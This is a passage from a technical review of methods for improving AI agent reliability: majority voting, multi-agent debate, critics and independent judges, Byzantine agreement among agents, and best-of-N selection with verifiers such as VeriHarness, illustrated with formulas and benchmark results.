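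Changing the prompt has helped little. When Kohli reworded the instructions or reversed the order of the labels for all nine models, the effective number of votes stayed at about 2.2. It fell to 1.9 when the models wrote out their reasoning. Each test gave every model the same new prompt, so the results don't show what happens when a group uses a mix of prompts. *SynthAVE* did mix prompts and found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so using a different family made judges more independent than using a different prompt.

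The benefit of mixing model families varies widely. Patel and colleagues reported a correlation of only 0.08 across families in the Six Sigma Agent, which would make nine votes equivalent to 5.5 independent ones. In Kohli's tests, models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of votes from 2.2 to 1.9, while removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the group of nine raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Weighting votes by each model's accuracy hardly helped, because models that share an error still outvote the others.

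LEAD offers the best evidence that changing the model's input helps. It used the same model throughout, but its forecasts could start from a position before a hard move, and the share of n = 13 puzzles that o4-mini solved rose from zero to 76%. Part of the gain may come from the extra computation, although Pushkin and Abbé report that adding more ordinary votes did not help.

New evidence can also settle a question that voting can't. Suppose the migration agent finds the date 03/04/2021 in a customer record and must decide whether it means March 4 or April 3. Several models might all choose March 4 because they have seen more dates in the American format. But if another record from the same source contains 25/12/2020, the agent can infer that dates from that source put the day first.

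## Agents that criticise one another and try to agree

If only one of several agents has found the record dated 25/12/2020, the others vote without that information. If the agents exchanged messages before deciding, that agent could show the others the record. Designers arrange such exchanges in three main ways. In a debate, all the agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. In a critic arrangement, one agent does the work and another reviews it. An agreement protocol is a fixed set of rules for exchanging messages that brings the sound members of a group to the same decision, even if other members fail or lie.

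### A round of debate

Du and colleagues introduced a widely used form of debate in 2023. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Each agent answers the question without seeing any other answer.
2. The harness sends every agent the question again, together with the group's answers from the previous round.
3. All the agents write new answers at the same time.
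4. After a set number of rounds, the harness takes the most common answer.

Because the procedure ends with a vote, any gain over a single agent might come from the vote and not from the discussion. Choi and colleagues separated the two by also counting the votes before any discussion. They used five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, which covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and human preferences. In the sparse version of debate, each agent sees only some of the other answers. In the centralised version, one agent reads them all and writes the updated answer. The table shows average accuracy:

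| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse debate, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Centralised debate, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

On average, voting without debate beat every form of debate for both models. For Qwen, the gap after two rounds came entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. The two methods were practically equal on the other six sets. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 94.3% on school mathematics with voting and 94.0% after two rounds of debate. Debate did slightly better than voting on medical questions when the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist (84.2% against 82.4%).

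### Why discussion leaves average belief unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right reading of a date and 2 for the wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. After each round, it adds one to the matching count for every answer it has seen.

If five such agents debate, about three of their five answers will be right. The expected new counts are 6 and 4, so the expected belief in the right answer is still 60%. If all five answers happen to be right, the belief rises to 80%, and if only one is right, it falls to 40%. In general, an agent with belief p and a total count of A, which sees n answers from agents with an average belief of q, has an expected new belief of

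(Ap + nq) / (A + n)

When q equals p, this is p. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value.

A vote does better than the average agent because it combines several answers. In the example, the majority of the five agents' first answers is right 68% of the time. After one round of discussion, the average agent is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 67% of the time because the discussion shifted all five agents in the same direction.

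The two main assumptions behind the result are that an agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it hears from, and that every answer counts equally, however good the argument for it. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly level from round to round, as the model predicts. The arithmetic results fit the model less well. After three rounds, Qwen's final vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 81% for a single agent, so wrong answers may have influenced the agents more than right ones did.

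A better-informed member is not enough to break the pattern. Choi and colleagues extend the analysis to agents with different beliefs and find that a measure of the group's collective belief is still a martingale. The informed agent strengthens the others' belief in the right answer, but they weaken its own. The group improves on average only if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. New evidence, such as the record dated 25/12/2020, could give them that influence, and arguments may sometimes do so too. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, cite a result from another kind of debate, in which persuasive models arguing opposite sides help a weaker judge find the truthful answer.

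Choi and colleagues tested the effect of such an imbalance by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was right. This raised Qwen's accuracy after five rounds to 82.9%. This method requires knowing the right answer, and part of the gain may come from giving each agent several chances to find it. They also tried two rules that a real system could use. One has an agent keep its answer if it matches the majority, and the other has it adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. Both rules improved on ordinary debate, but the best average was 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% from voting without discussion.

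### Critics, and judges that work apart

A critic can have more influence than a debater because its role is to find faults, but it does harm when it rejects too much correct work, as the untrained critics in *CAST* did. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) cites a more successful design, in which verifiers that draw on the conversation with the customer raised pass^4 on airline tasks by 6 to 12 points. Critics, like other judges, are more useful when they have outside evidence or training.

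Several judges can also review a step without talking to one another, so that none can sway the rest. Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, use three judges to check each step as a model reasons about an image. One judge checks whether the step matches the image, another whether it follows from earlier steps, and the third whether it stays on the question. Each returns a score from 0 to 1 without seeing the other scores. Software then calculates where the judges would settle if each weighed its own score against the others':

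s = (m + λr) / (1 + λ)

Here r is the judge's original score, s is its adjusted score, m is the average adjusted score of the other two judges, and λ sets how strongly s is kept close to r. The researchers set λ to 1.5 for the visual judge, 1.0 for the logical judge and 0.8 for the relevance judge. The three equations have a single solution, which the software finds directly. It accepts a step if the average adjusted score is above 0.6 and the adjusted scores differ from that average by less than 0.1 on average.

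Suppose the visual and relevance judges both give a step 0.9 and the logical judge gives it 0.3. The adjusted scores are 0.80, 0.77 and 0.54. Their average, 0.71, is high enough, but the software rejects the step because the scores are too far apart, with an average distance of 0.11 from their mean. It would have accepted the step if all three judges had given 0.7, although the average before adjustment is 0.7 in both cases.

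The paper states that the adjustment never changes the average, but this is true only when all three judges have the same λ. In the example, the average rises from 0.70 to 0.71. If the visual judge had given the 0.3 instead, the average would have fallen to 0.66, because that judge adjusts its score less. With equal values of λ, the formula would only shrink every judge's distance from the average by the same factor, and a simple limit on the spread of the original scores would work just as well. Any advantage over such a limit must therefore come from the unequal values, which the researchers chose by hand.

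VERDICT improved accuracy by up to 5.95% on six benchmarks and never lowered it. The benchmarks tested reasoning about images, not agents that act. VERDICT also treats agreement between judges as a sign that a step is valid, so it would approve a wrong step if three judges made the same error.

### Teams compared with single agents

Agents in a team can divide up work as well as answer a single question together. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the members work alone and software joins their results without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the members debate with one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also allows some direct contact between members.

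The researchers tested these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, 260 combinations in all. The table compares average success for the single agent and the centralised team:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% |
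| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% |

Financial analysis suited the team because members could study regulatory news, company filings and operations separately, but PlanCraft tasks contain little work to divide. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. The team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. Independent teams did even worse on PlanCraft, at 17.0%.

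Kim and colleagues conclude that a team tends to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and to hurt when it succeeds more often. The threshold comes from a statistical model in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236b, where b is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at b = 0.17, which the paper converts to 45%. But the 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. In the table, the centralised team improved substantially on only one of the three benchmarks below 45%. The rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each combination was tested on only 20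 tasks.

The comparison is also less even than the paper suggests. It describes the budgets as equal, but centralised teams had almost the same average success rate with less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens.

In October 2026, Yang and Shi published a test of the 45% rule in customer service, where Kim and colleagues had not tried it. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 simulated conversations on τ²-bench with six models. They compared a single agent with a centralised team of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy advisor, and limited the tokens each side could write. Across the 12 combinations of model and task area in the main analysis, the team scored 28 points lower on average (95% interval 12 to 44). In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points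 lower. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

The team did not measurably reduce wrong changes to the database, which was the main way it was expected to help. Its design may be part of the problem, since the orchestrator never saw the exact tool specifications and the database agent departed from about three-quarters of the write orders it was given. Yang and Shi prepared a fix but did not rerun the full test. The result also depended on the simulated customer. In one case near 45%, a different customer model turned a tie into a 10-point gain for the team. The study is good evidence against assuming that a team will help, but weaker evidence about what a better-built team could do.

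### How errors spread through a team

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the run records, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, the factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3, and it could not have exceeded about 2 because a single agent already failed about half of the tasks. In the statistical model, the larger factors had no significant effect on success once the researchers had accounted for the other measures.

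There is better evidence that checking within a team removes some errors. Teams whose members checked one another or had an orchestrator had a factual error rate that was on average 22.7% lower than a single agent's, while the rate for independent teams was 4.6% higher. Centralised teams were especially good at keeping track of facts established earlier. Misread messages and conflicting assignments occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

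A simple calculation shows what an orchestrator can contribute. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n agents that each do a separate part of a task and make an error with probability p. If the orchestrator catches a share d of the errors independently, the team fails with probability

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

If four agents each fail on their part 5% of the time (p = 5%), the team fails 18.5% of the time when nobody checks the work, and 4.9% when the orchestrator catches three-quarters of the errors. The paper compares this with one agent's 5% failure rate on one part. A single agent doing all four parts would also fail 18.5% of the time, so the gain comes from the checking rather than from using several agents.

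Errors can also pass between agents that read one another's messages. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) borrows a model from the study of epidemics. In each round, an error passes along a connection at rate β, and agents drop it at rate δ. It spreads at first if

βρ > δ

where ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connections, measures how densely the agents are connected. For six agents with two-way connections, ρ is 5 if everyone is connected to everyone, 2.2 if five agents are connected only to a central one, and 1.8 if they form a line. If β is 10%, agents must drop errors at a rate above 50% per round to stop the spread in the fully connected group, but only 22% and 18% in the other two. The model's curves followed the observed spread closely, although the researchers fitted its parameters to those same observations, and in some settings the fitted δ was close to zero.

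Dense connections between agents can help when messages are damaged. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with 29,000 runs in which researchers introduced faults into messages between agents. Groups without a hierarchy still completed 53% of their tasks, while hierarchies and chains completed about 3%, because evidence could reach agents in the flat groups by another path. An orchestrator may catch a worker's mistake, but the whole team depends on the messages that pass through the orchestrator.

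### Agreement when some members are faulty

In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied how a group can agree when some members may lie and tell different members different things. They called this the Byzantine generals problem, and engineers still call such members Byzantine. A group that relies on ordinary messages needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f Byzantine ones, so it needs at least four to tolerate one.

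Suppose agents A, B and C must decide whether to switch customers to the new database. A tells B to switch, but C tells B that A said to wait. B can't know whether A gave two different instructions or C misreported the one it received. If there is a fourth agent, D, then B, C and D can tell each other what A said to them, and each can follow the majority of the three reports. If A lies, B, C and D still compare the same three reports and reach the same decision. If D lies, B and C still have two matching reports each.

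The protocol guarantees that the sound agents will agree, but they can agree on a wrong answer. If they all start with the same proposal, they must adopt it, so if every sound agent reads 03/04/2021 as March 4, the group must settle on March 4, even if the customer meant April 3. An agent that follows the rules counts as sound even if it holds a false belief, so the 3f + 1 rule doesn't protect against a shared error.

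Patel and colleagues treat errors in the Six Sigma Agent as crashes, for which 2f + 1 members are enough. But a crashed member returns nothing, while a model that makes a mistake returns a wrong answer. Voting still works with 2f + 1 members because the harness collects the answers itself, so no agent can send different answers to different members, and three matching right answers outvote two wrong ones.

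Wang and colleagues also mention the classical result that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one member may crash. Practical protocols therefore assume some limit on delays.

Language models may also fail to follow a protocol. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these starting numbers within 50 rounds. In each round, the agents sent one another a proposal with a reason, then voted on whether to stop. They had no stake in which number won. Even with no malicious agents, 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement (67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with Qwen3-8B). Larger groups did worse. Merely telling the Qwen3-14B agents that malicious members might be present lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

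Adding even one malicious agent to eight honest ones sharply reduced agreement. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), groups with 15 honest agents that used Llama 3.2 3B also failed to agree in some cases where theory guarantees agreement is possible. That guarantee applies to agents that follow the prescribed rule exactly, which a language model may not do.

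Both studies used small models, and stronger ones may do better. But when all the agents are honest, a few lines of code can solve this game by choosing the lowest starting number. A designer who needs a common decision can put the agreement protocol in the harness and have the agents supply the proposals.

### A theory of networks of checks

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik study a different way for agents to combine what they know. They divide a task into many small claims, each true or false, and connect them through checks that each cover a few claims. An agent or a check may return nothing, and a message may get lost, but they assume that any verdict that arrives is right.

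One example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. The third step contains an error, 2k + 2j = 2(k + j + 1). In a simplified version, agents confirm steps 1 and 2, but the agents assigned to steps 3 and 4 run out of time. A joint check of steps 2 and 4 passes, so step 4 is right. A joint check of steps 1, 2 and 3 fails, and since steps 1 and 2 are right, step 3 must be wrong. The group finds the error even though no agent finished checking that step on its own.

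A passed check confirms every claim it covers, but a failed check shows only that at least one of them is false. Agents can identify the false claim only if they know all the others are true. If a failed check covers two unresolved claims and nothing else distinguishes them, more rounds of messages won't show which is false. The designer has to add a check that covers only one of them.

For large random networks, the theory predicts how many claims will stay unresolved. The simplest case uses parity checks, which report whether the number of true claims in a group is odd or even. Few real verifiers ask this, but the mathematics is already familiar from error-correcting codes. If each claim belongs to three checks, each check covers six claims, and a share ε of the agents return nothing, the chance x that a message leaves its claim unresolved changes in each round to

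ε(1 − (1 − x)^5)^2

With ε = 40%, repeated rounds bring x to zero and the network resolves practically every claim. With ε = 45%, x stays near 36%, and about 32% of the claims remain unresolved however long the agents continue. Near the threshold, a slightly higher response rate can therefore resolve many more claims.

These results suit proof checkers, which sometimes time out but don't certify a false proof. They don't cover confident wrong verdicts or failures that occur together, so they barely apply to a group of judges that share a misconception. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik also exclude programs that pass a fixed set of tests but are still wrong.

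## Running the whole task several times and choosing a result

A harness can also have the agent do the whole task several times and keep one of the results. Researchers call this best-of-N selection, where N is the number of attempts. It doesn't require dividing the task into steps, and an error in one attempt can't spread to the others. But it works only if at least one attempt is correct and a verifier picks a correct one.

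### More attempts and the selection gap

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran an agent using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 times on each bug in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. A single attempt fixed 15.9% of the bugs, while at least one of 250 attempts fixed 56%. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model fixed more bugs than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the cost. But the benchmark's hidden tests identified the successful attempts, and a developer with a new bug doesn't have those tests.

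The same researchers also had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 128 problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, where no tests exist to check the answers. At least one of 100 answers was right on 82.9% of the problems, and at least one of 10,000 on 98.4%. Over the same range, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%, whether they were chosen by majority voting or by a model trained to score answers. The selection gap, which is the difference between the best attempt in a set and the one the verifier picks, reached 57 points. Majority voting can't find a right answer that appears only a few times in 10,000. A better verifier might, because the rare right answers don't seem to be guesses. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 right answers to easier school problems and found it sound in 96 cases.

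Extra attempts help less when they all fail on the same tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that the true figure is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Best-of-N also works poorly on long tasks if the agent makes errors it doesn't correct. At 99% accuracy per step, five attempts at a 100-step task include at least one correct run about 90% of the time. At 1,000 steps, the agent would need about 16,000 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one correct run. Repeating the whole task therefore makes sense mainly when the agent already completes it fairly often.

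### How an imperfect verifier limits the gain

Suppose an attempt is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right attempts with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. If the harness picks at random among the accepted attempts, Iyengar shows that its choice is right with probability

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

where a = τp is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s = a + f(1 − p) is the chance that it is accepted at all. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. It approaches 1 as N grows, so success can never exceed a/s, the share of accepted attempts that are right.

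This table assumes that 30% of attempts are right, and that the verifier rejects 10% of right attempts and accepts 20% of wrong ones:

| Attempts | At least one is right | The chosen one is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 5 | 83% | 61% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 66% |

After ten attempts, only a better verifier would help. Halving the share of wrong results it accepts, to 10%, would raise the limit on the success rate from 66% to 79%. The limit is much lower on hard tasks. If only 5% of attempts are right, the original verifier can't raise the success rate above 19%, even though 50 attempts would include a right one 92% of the time.

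With a single attempt, the verifier lowers the success rate, because the harness has nothing to submit if the verifier rejects a correct result. Iyengar found this in a coding agent's attempts at SWE-bench Verified, where the agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs in one attempt but only 25.1% when the harness discarded patches that a judge scored below 0.5. Iyengar's planning method, which chooses settings from a small labelled sample, used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

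Changing the agent can also change the verifier's miss rate. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A designer who switches to a stronger model therefore has to measure the verifier's errors again.

### Ways to choose

The simplest method is a majority vote on the final answer. Reports and spreadsheets rarely match exactly, so for these the harness can pick the attempt that agrees most with the others. A judge can also score each attempt, and the harness takes the one with the highest score. In a pairwise tournament, the judge compares two attempts at a time. Ten attempts form 45 pairs, so a full tournament needs many more calls than scoring each attempt once. A model can also read all the attempts and merge them into a new result.

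Asking more judges doesn't always improve the choice. Iyengar compared a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a judge picked at random from a group of eight. On mathematics problems, the majority accepted 2.6% more of the right answers but 5.2% more of the wrong ones, so the final choice hardly improved. The judges shared many errors: a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. With 64 answers to choose from, the majority vote raised success by 4.8 points.

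The evidence on merging is mixed. *TRACE* (2026) tested a small selector on multi-step web research questions. The selector picks one of the existing attempts, based on the documents that different attempts have in common. It averaged 78.6%, which was 3.1 points better than majority voting and 1.6 points better than the best merging method, in which Qwen3-32B read every attempt and wrote a new answer. But merging did better than majority voting on the longer documents in the *VeriHarness* experiment described below. A research question often has one short answer, which some attempt may already have found, while a report may need its revenue figure from one attempt and its legal analysis from another.

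Combining parts of different attempts is safer when the parts don't depend on each other. The migration agent's records are largely independent, so a harness could take customer 4471's record from one attempt and customer 4472's from another. Parts of a software patch can depend on each other, so half of one patch may not work with half of another.

### Finer scores and cheaper tournaments

Judges that use a short scale often give two attempts the same score. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave tied scores in 27% of comparisons between attempts on Terminal-Bench. The paper proposes a way to get more information from the same judge without training it.

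Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. An ordinary judge reports only the most likely score, while LLM-as-a-Verifier averages all the possible scores, weighted by probability. Suppose a judge assigns 5 out of 5 a probability of 60% for one attempt and 90% for another, with 4 as the only alternative. Both attempts would get a written score of 5, but their averages would be 4.6 and 4.9. The full method uses 20 score levels and averages over several criteria and repeated evaluations.

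Kwok and colleagues tested each part on pairs of one successful and one failed attempt from Terminal-Bench, and measured how often the successful attempt scored higher:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over 20 score levels, compared with using only the likeliest score | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| 16 evaluations, compared with one | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Three criteria, compared with any one of them | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

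The three criteria are that the attempt meets every requirement, its output has the expected form, and the logs contain no signs of failure.

In one task, the agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish, then compared the two outputs. In the failed attempt, it gave up on that run, ran the original query on a modified copy of the database, and compared the new query's output with that result. Over 100 evaluations, a judge using a five-point scale scored the successful attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. A judge using weighted averages over 20 levels scored the successful attempt higher 77 times and the failed one higher 23 times. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because breaking the 88 ties by coin toss would have given the first judge about 56 correct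 choices.

To save comparisons, the harness first arranges the attempts in a random ring and has the judge compare neighbours. Each attempt appears once in first position and once in second, which offsets any preference the judge has for a position. The judge then compares every attempt with the few that did best in the ring. Kwok and colleagues tested this with 20 attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, where a single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. A full tournament took 13,111 comparisons and raised the success rate to 67.4%. Comparing all attempts with only the top three took 4,723 comparisons and reached 66.2%, about one task fewer.

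The paper's main tests used stronger agents and fewer attempts, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge:

| Benchmark and attempts | Single attempt | Chosen attempt | Perfect selection | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The last column shows the gain over a single attempt divided by the gain from perfect selection. The Terminal-Bench gain is three tasks out of 89. On SWE-bench Verified, the chosen attempts beat Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three models, by 1.4 points, or seven tasks out of 500. On MedAgentBench, which simulates work with electronic health records, choosing among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised success from 70.2% to 73.3%.

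The largest improvement over an ordinary judge came on RoboRewardBench, where the judge watches two videos of a robot and decides which shows more progress. Qwen 3.6 35B chose correctly 70.8% of the time with ordinary scores and 87.4% with the full method. The best specially trained robotics model reached 81.4%.

The method needs the probabilities behind each score, which the public interfaces to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 don't return. Kwok and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of two attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash score them using that analysis. This identified the successful attempt 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% when GPT-5.5 wrote the scores itself.

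Scores can also track an unfinished run, though less reliably than the paper suggests when it proposes using them as an early warning that an agent is going wrong. The rank correlation between step number and score was 0.85 in successful runs and 0.77 in failed ones, so a rising score is weak evidence that a run will succeed.

### What ten attempts agree on

Better scoring can't help when every attempt contains the same mistake. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened when Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each of 434 tasks ten times. The tasks came from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work. The researchers treated each item in the grading guide as a claim that the finished work should make, such as a revenue figure or a conclusion about a contract. Claude then grouped the values that the ten attempts gave for each claim, and the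 benchmark's grades showed which values were right.

The attempts agreed on 917 claims and disagreed on 775. They were wrong on 34% of the claims they agreed on. On the disputed claims, at least one attempt was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time. Choosing the most common value for every claim would therefore be right about 57% of the time. Choosing a right value whenever one existed would raise that to about 70%, the limit for any method that chooses among existing values.

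The 34% includes omissions as well as wrong figures, because an item that all ten attempts left out counts as a unanimous error. The rate may be lower on easier tasks, since a single attempt by Opus 4.8 scored only 35.8% on this benchmark.

### Checking disputed and unanimous claims

VeriHarness is a verification system that treats disagreement and agreement as separate problems. The verifier uses the same model as the agent. It can't see the grading guide or the right answers, but it can read the source files, run calculations and inspect every attempt.

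Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a task that asks for a company's 2025 revenue, taken from its final financial report. Two attempts use a draft and give 100 million. A third uses the final report and gives 120 million. All three label the amount as US dollars. VeriHarness then works as follows:

1. A disagreement resolver looks for evidence that can decide between the competing figures. The version history shows that the final report replaced the draft, which supports 120 million.
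2. In a separate context, a consensus challenger looks for evidence against what all the attempts share. The source file's metadata shows that the currency is euros.
3. A fresh copy of the model reads both sets of findings, which it can accept, overturn or leave unresolved. It picks the attempt with the fewest serious defects and writes a plan for correcting it. This stage is called adjudication.
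4. The model revises the chosen attempt to say 120 million euros and attaches a record of the evidence.

A majority vote would have given 100 million dollars, and perfect selection 120 million dollars. Only the revision produces the right answer.

The resolver can reject all the proposed values if the evidence contradicts them. The challenger has a harder job because it has no conflicting values to guide its search. It recalculates figures the attempts agree on, checks their shared interpretations against the sources, and compares the finished work with the request to find anything that all the attempts omitted.

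A library of 18 written skills, some with scripts, helps with this. The skills describe how to read different kinds of files, what evidence should settle a dispute, which mistakes tend to appear in every attempt, and how to edit the result safely. For example, the challenger might use one skill to check for unopened source documents.

### Results on five benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on APEX-Agents and four other benchmarks of work with documents, spreadsheets and code. Every method received the same ten attempts at each task. The table gives the average score over the five benchmarks, with the same model as agent and verifier:

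| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority voting | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Judge scores all ten | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Pairwise tournament | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Judge with access to files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Perfect selection | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Merging without checking sources | 49.9 | 52.3 |
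| Judge with files and tools, plus revision | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness with revision | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Selection by VeriHarness closed 30% of the gap for Opus and 28% for Flash. Majority voting closed 6% for Opus and 2% for Flash, and LLM-as-a-Verifier closed 12% and 15%. With revision, VeriHarness's gain was nearly half as large as the gain from perfect selection for Opus, and 40% as large for Flash. These last two figures aren't shares of the gap, because a revised result can be better than any of the original attempts.

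The score for perfect selection may also overstate what is achievable in practice. Perfect selection takes the attempt with the highest grade, and models do at least some of the grading on four of the five benchmarks. If grades vary by chance, the highest of ten will often overstate the attempt's quality. SpreadsheetBench 2 avoids this problem because software compares the cells with a reference workbook. On that benchmark, VeriHarness with revision raised Opus from 30.1 to 34.3 and Flash from 27.3 to 32.2, so the improvement doesn't depend on grading by a model.

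Almost all the benefit of selection came from tasks where the attempts disagreed. For Opus on APEX-Agents, the chosen attempt scored 6.1 points above the average of the ten attempts on disputed tasks, but only 0.6 points above on unanimous ones. This is expected, because choosing among ten versions of the same answer can't change it. If that answer is wrong, correcting it depends on the challenger and the revision.

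The challenger never rejected a claim that all ten attempts got right, but it left many shared errors in place. In about 70% of these cases, it checked a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step. For instance, checking the draft's arithmetic wouldn't reveal that the task asked for a different year.

### What each part contributes

To see which parts mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran the full system, including revision, with one part removed or changed:

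| Version | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Resolver and challenger share one context | 52.6 | 55.3 |
| No challenger | 51.5 | 54.3 |
| No skills | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| No resolver | 50.0 | 52.6 |

The resolver contributes more than the challenger, but each finds errors that the other misses. Separate contexts add less than a point.

Most of VeriHarness's advantage over a simpler design comes from its skills. The simpler design is a judge with the same tools that checks the attempts in a single context and revises one of them. With its skills, VeriHarness scores about three points higher than this judge, but without them the lead is only 0.6 to 0.7 points. The researchers wrote the skills partly from failures on development tasks, and the main averages cover whole benchmarks, so the test may include some tasks that were used to write the skills.

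A separate experiment kept the development and test tasks apart. Opus read failures and their grades, proposed changes to the skill library, and kept a new version if it did at least as well on the development tasks. Starting with no skills, this process raised the score on unseen APEX-Agents tasks by 11.0 points and on SpreadsheetBench 2 by 5.7. Both learned libraries did better than the ones people had written, and both included a rule that a recalculation doesn't confirm a result just because it matches the other attempts. The gains show that experience with a kind of work can improve the checks, but acquiring that experience required graded examples of the work.

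The surrounding software also affected the results for Opus. When the researchers ran the selection procedure inside the commercial coding tools Claude Code and Codex, the average fell from 53.7 to 51.7 and 52.2, respectively. Changing the software made almost no difference with Flash.

### The cost of repeating the task

Choosing among ten results cost much less than producing them. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each. At that average, ten attempts at a task cost about $40, while choosing among them with VeriHarness cost $1.44 using Flash and $3.92 using Opus. Revision cost about three times as much as selection. With Flash, LLM-as-a-Verifier cost ten times as much as VeriHarness selection and produced half the gain.

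The low prices depend on a discount for text the model has recently processed. Without it, selection would cost $5.40 with Flash and $13.06 with Opus. The comparison also gives every method ten attempts, so it doesn't show whether a single attempt would do as well if the agent spent the same money checking and revising its work.

### Why the attempts need separate copies

Each attempt has to start from the same state and must not affect the others. If ten migration agents wrote to one database, they would overwrite one another's records, and nobody could tell which agent had produced a good result. Each agent therefore needs its own copy of the new database. The verifier also must not change the evidence it checks. VeriHarness gives its verifier read-only access to the attempts and source files, cuts off its network connection, and lets it write only to an output folder.

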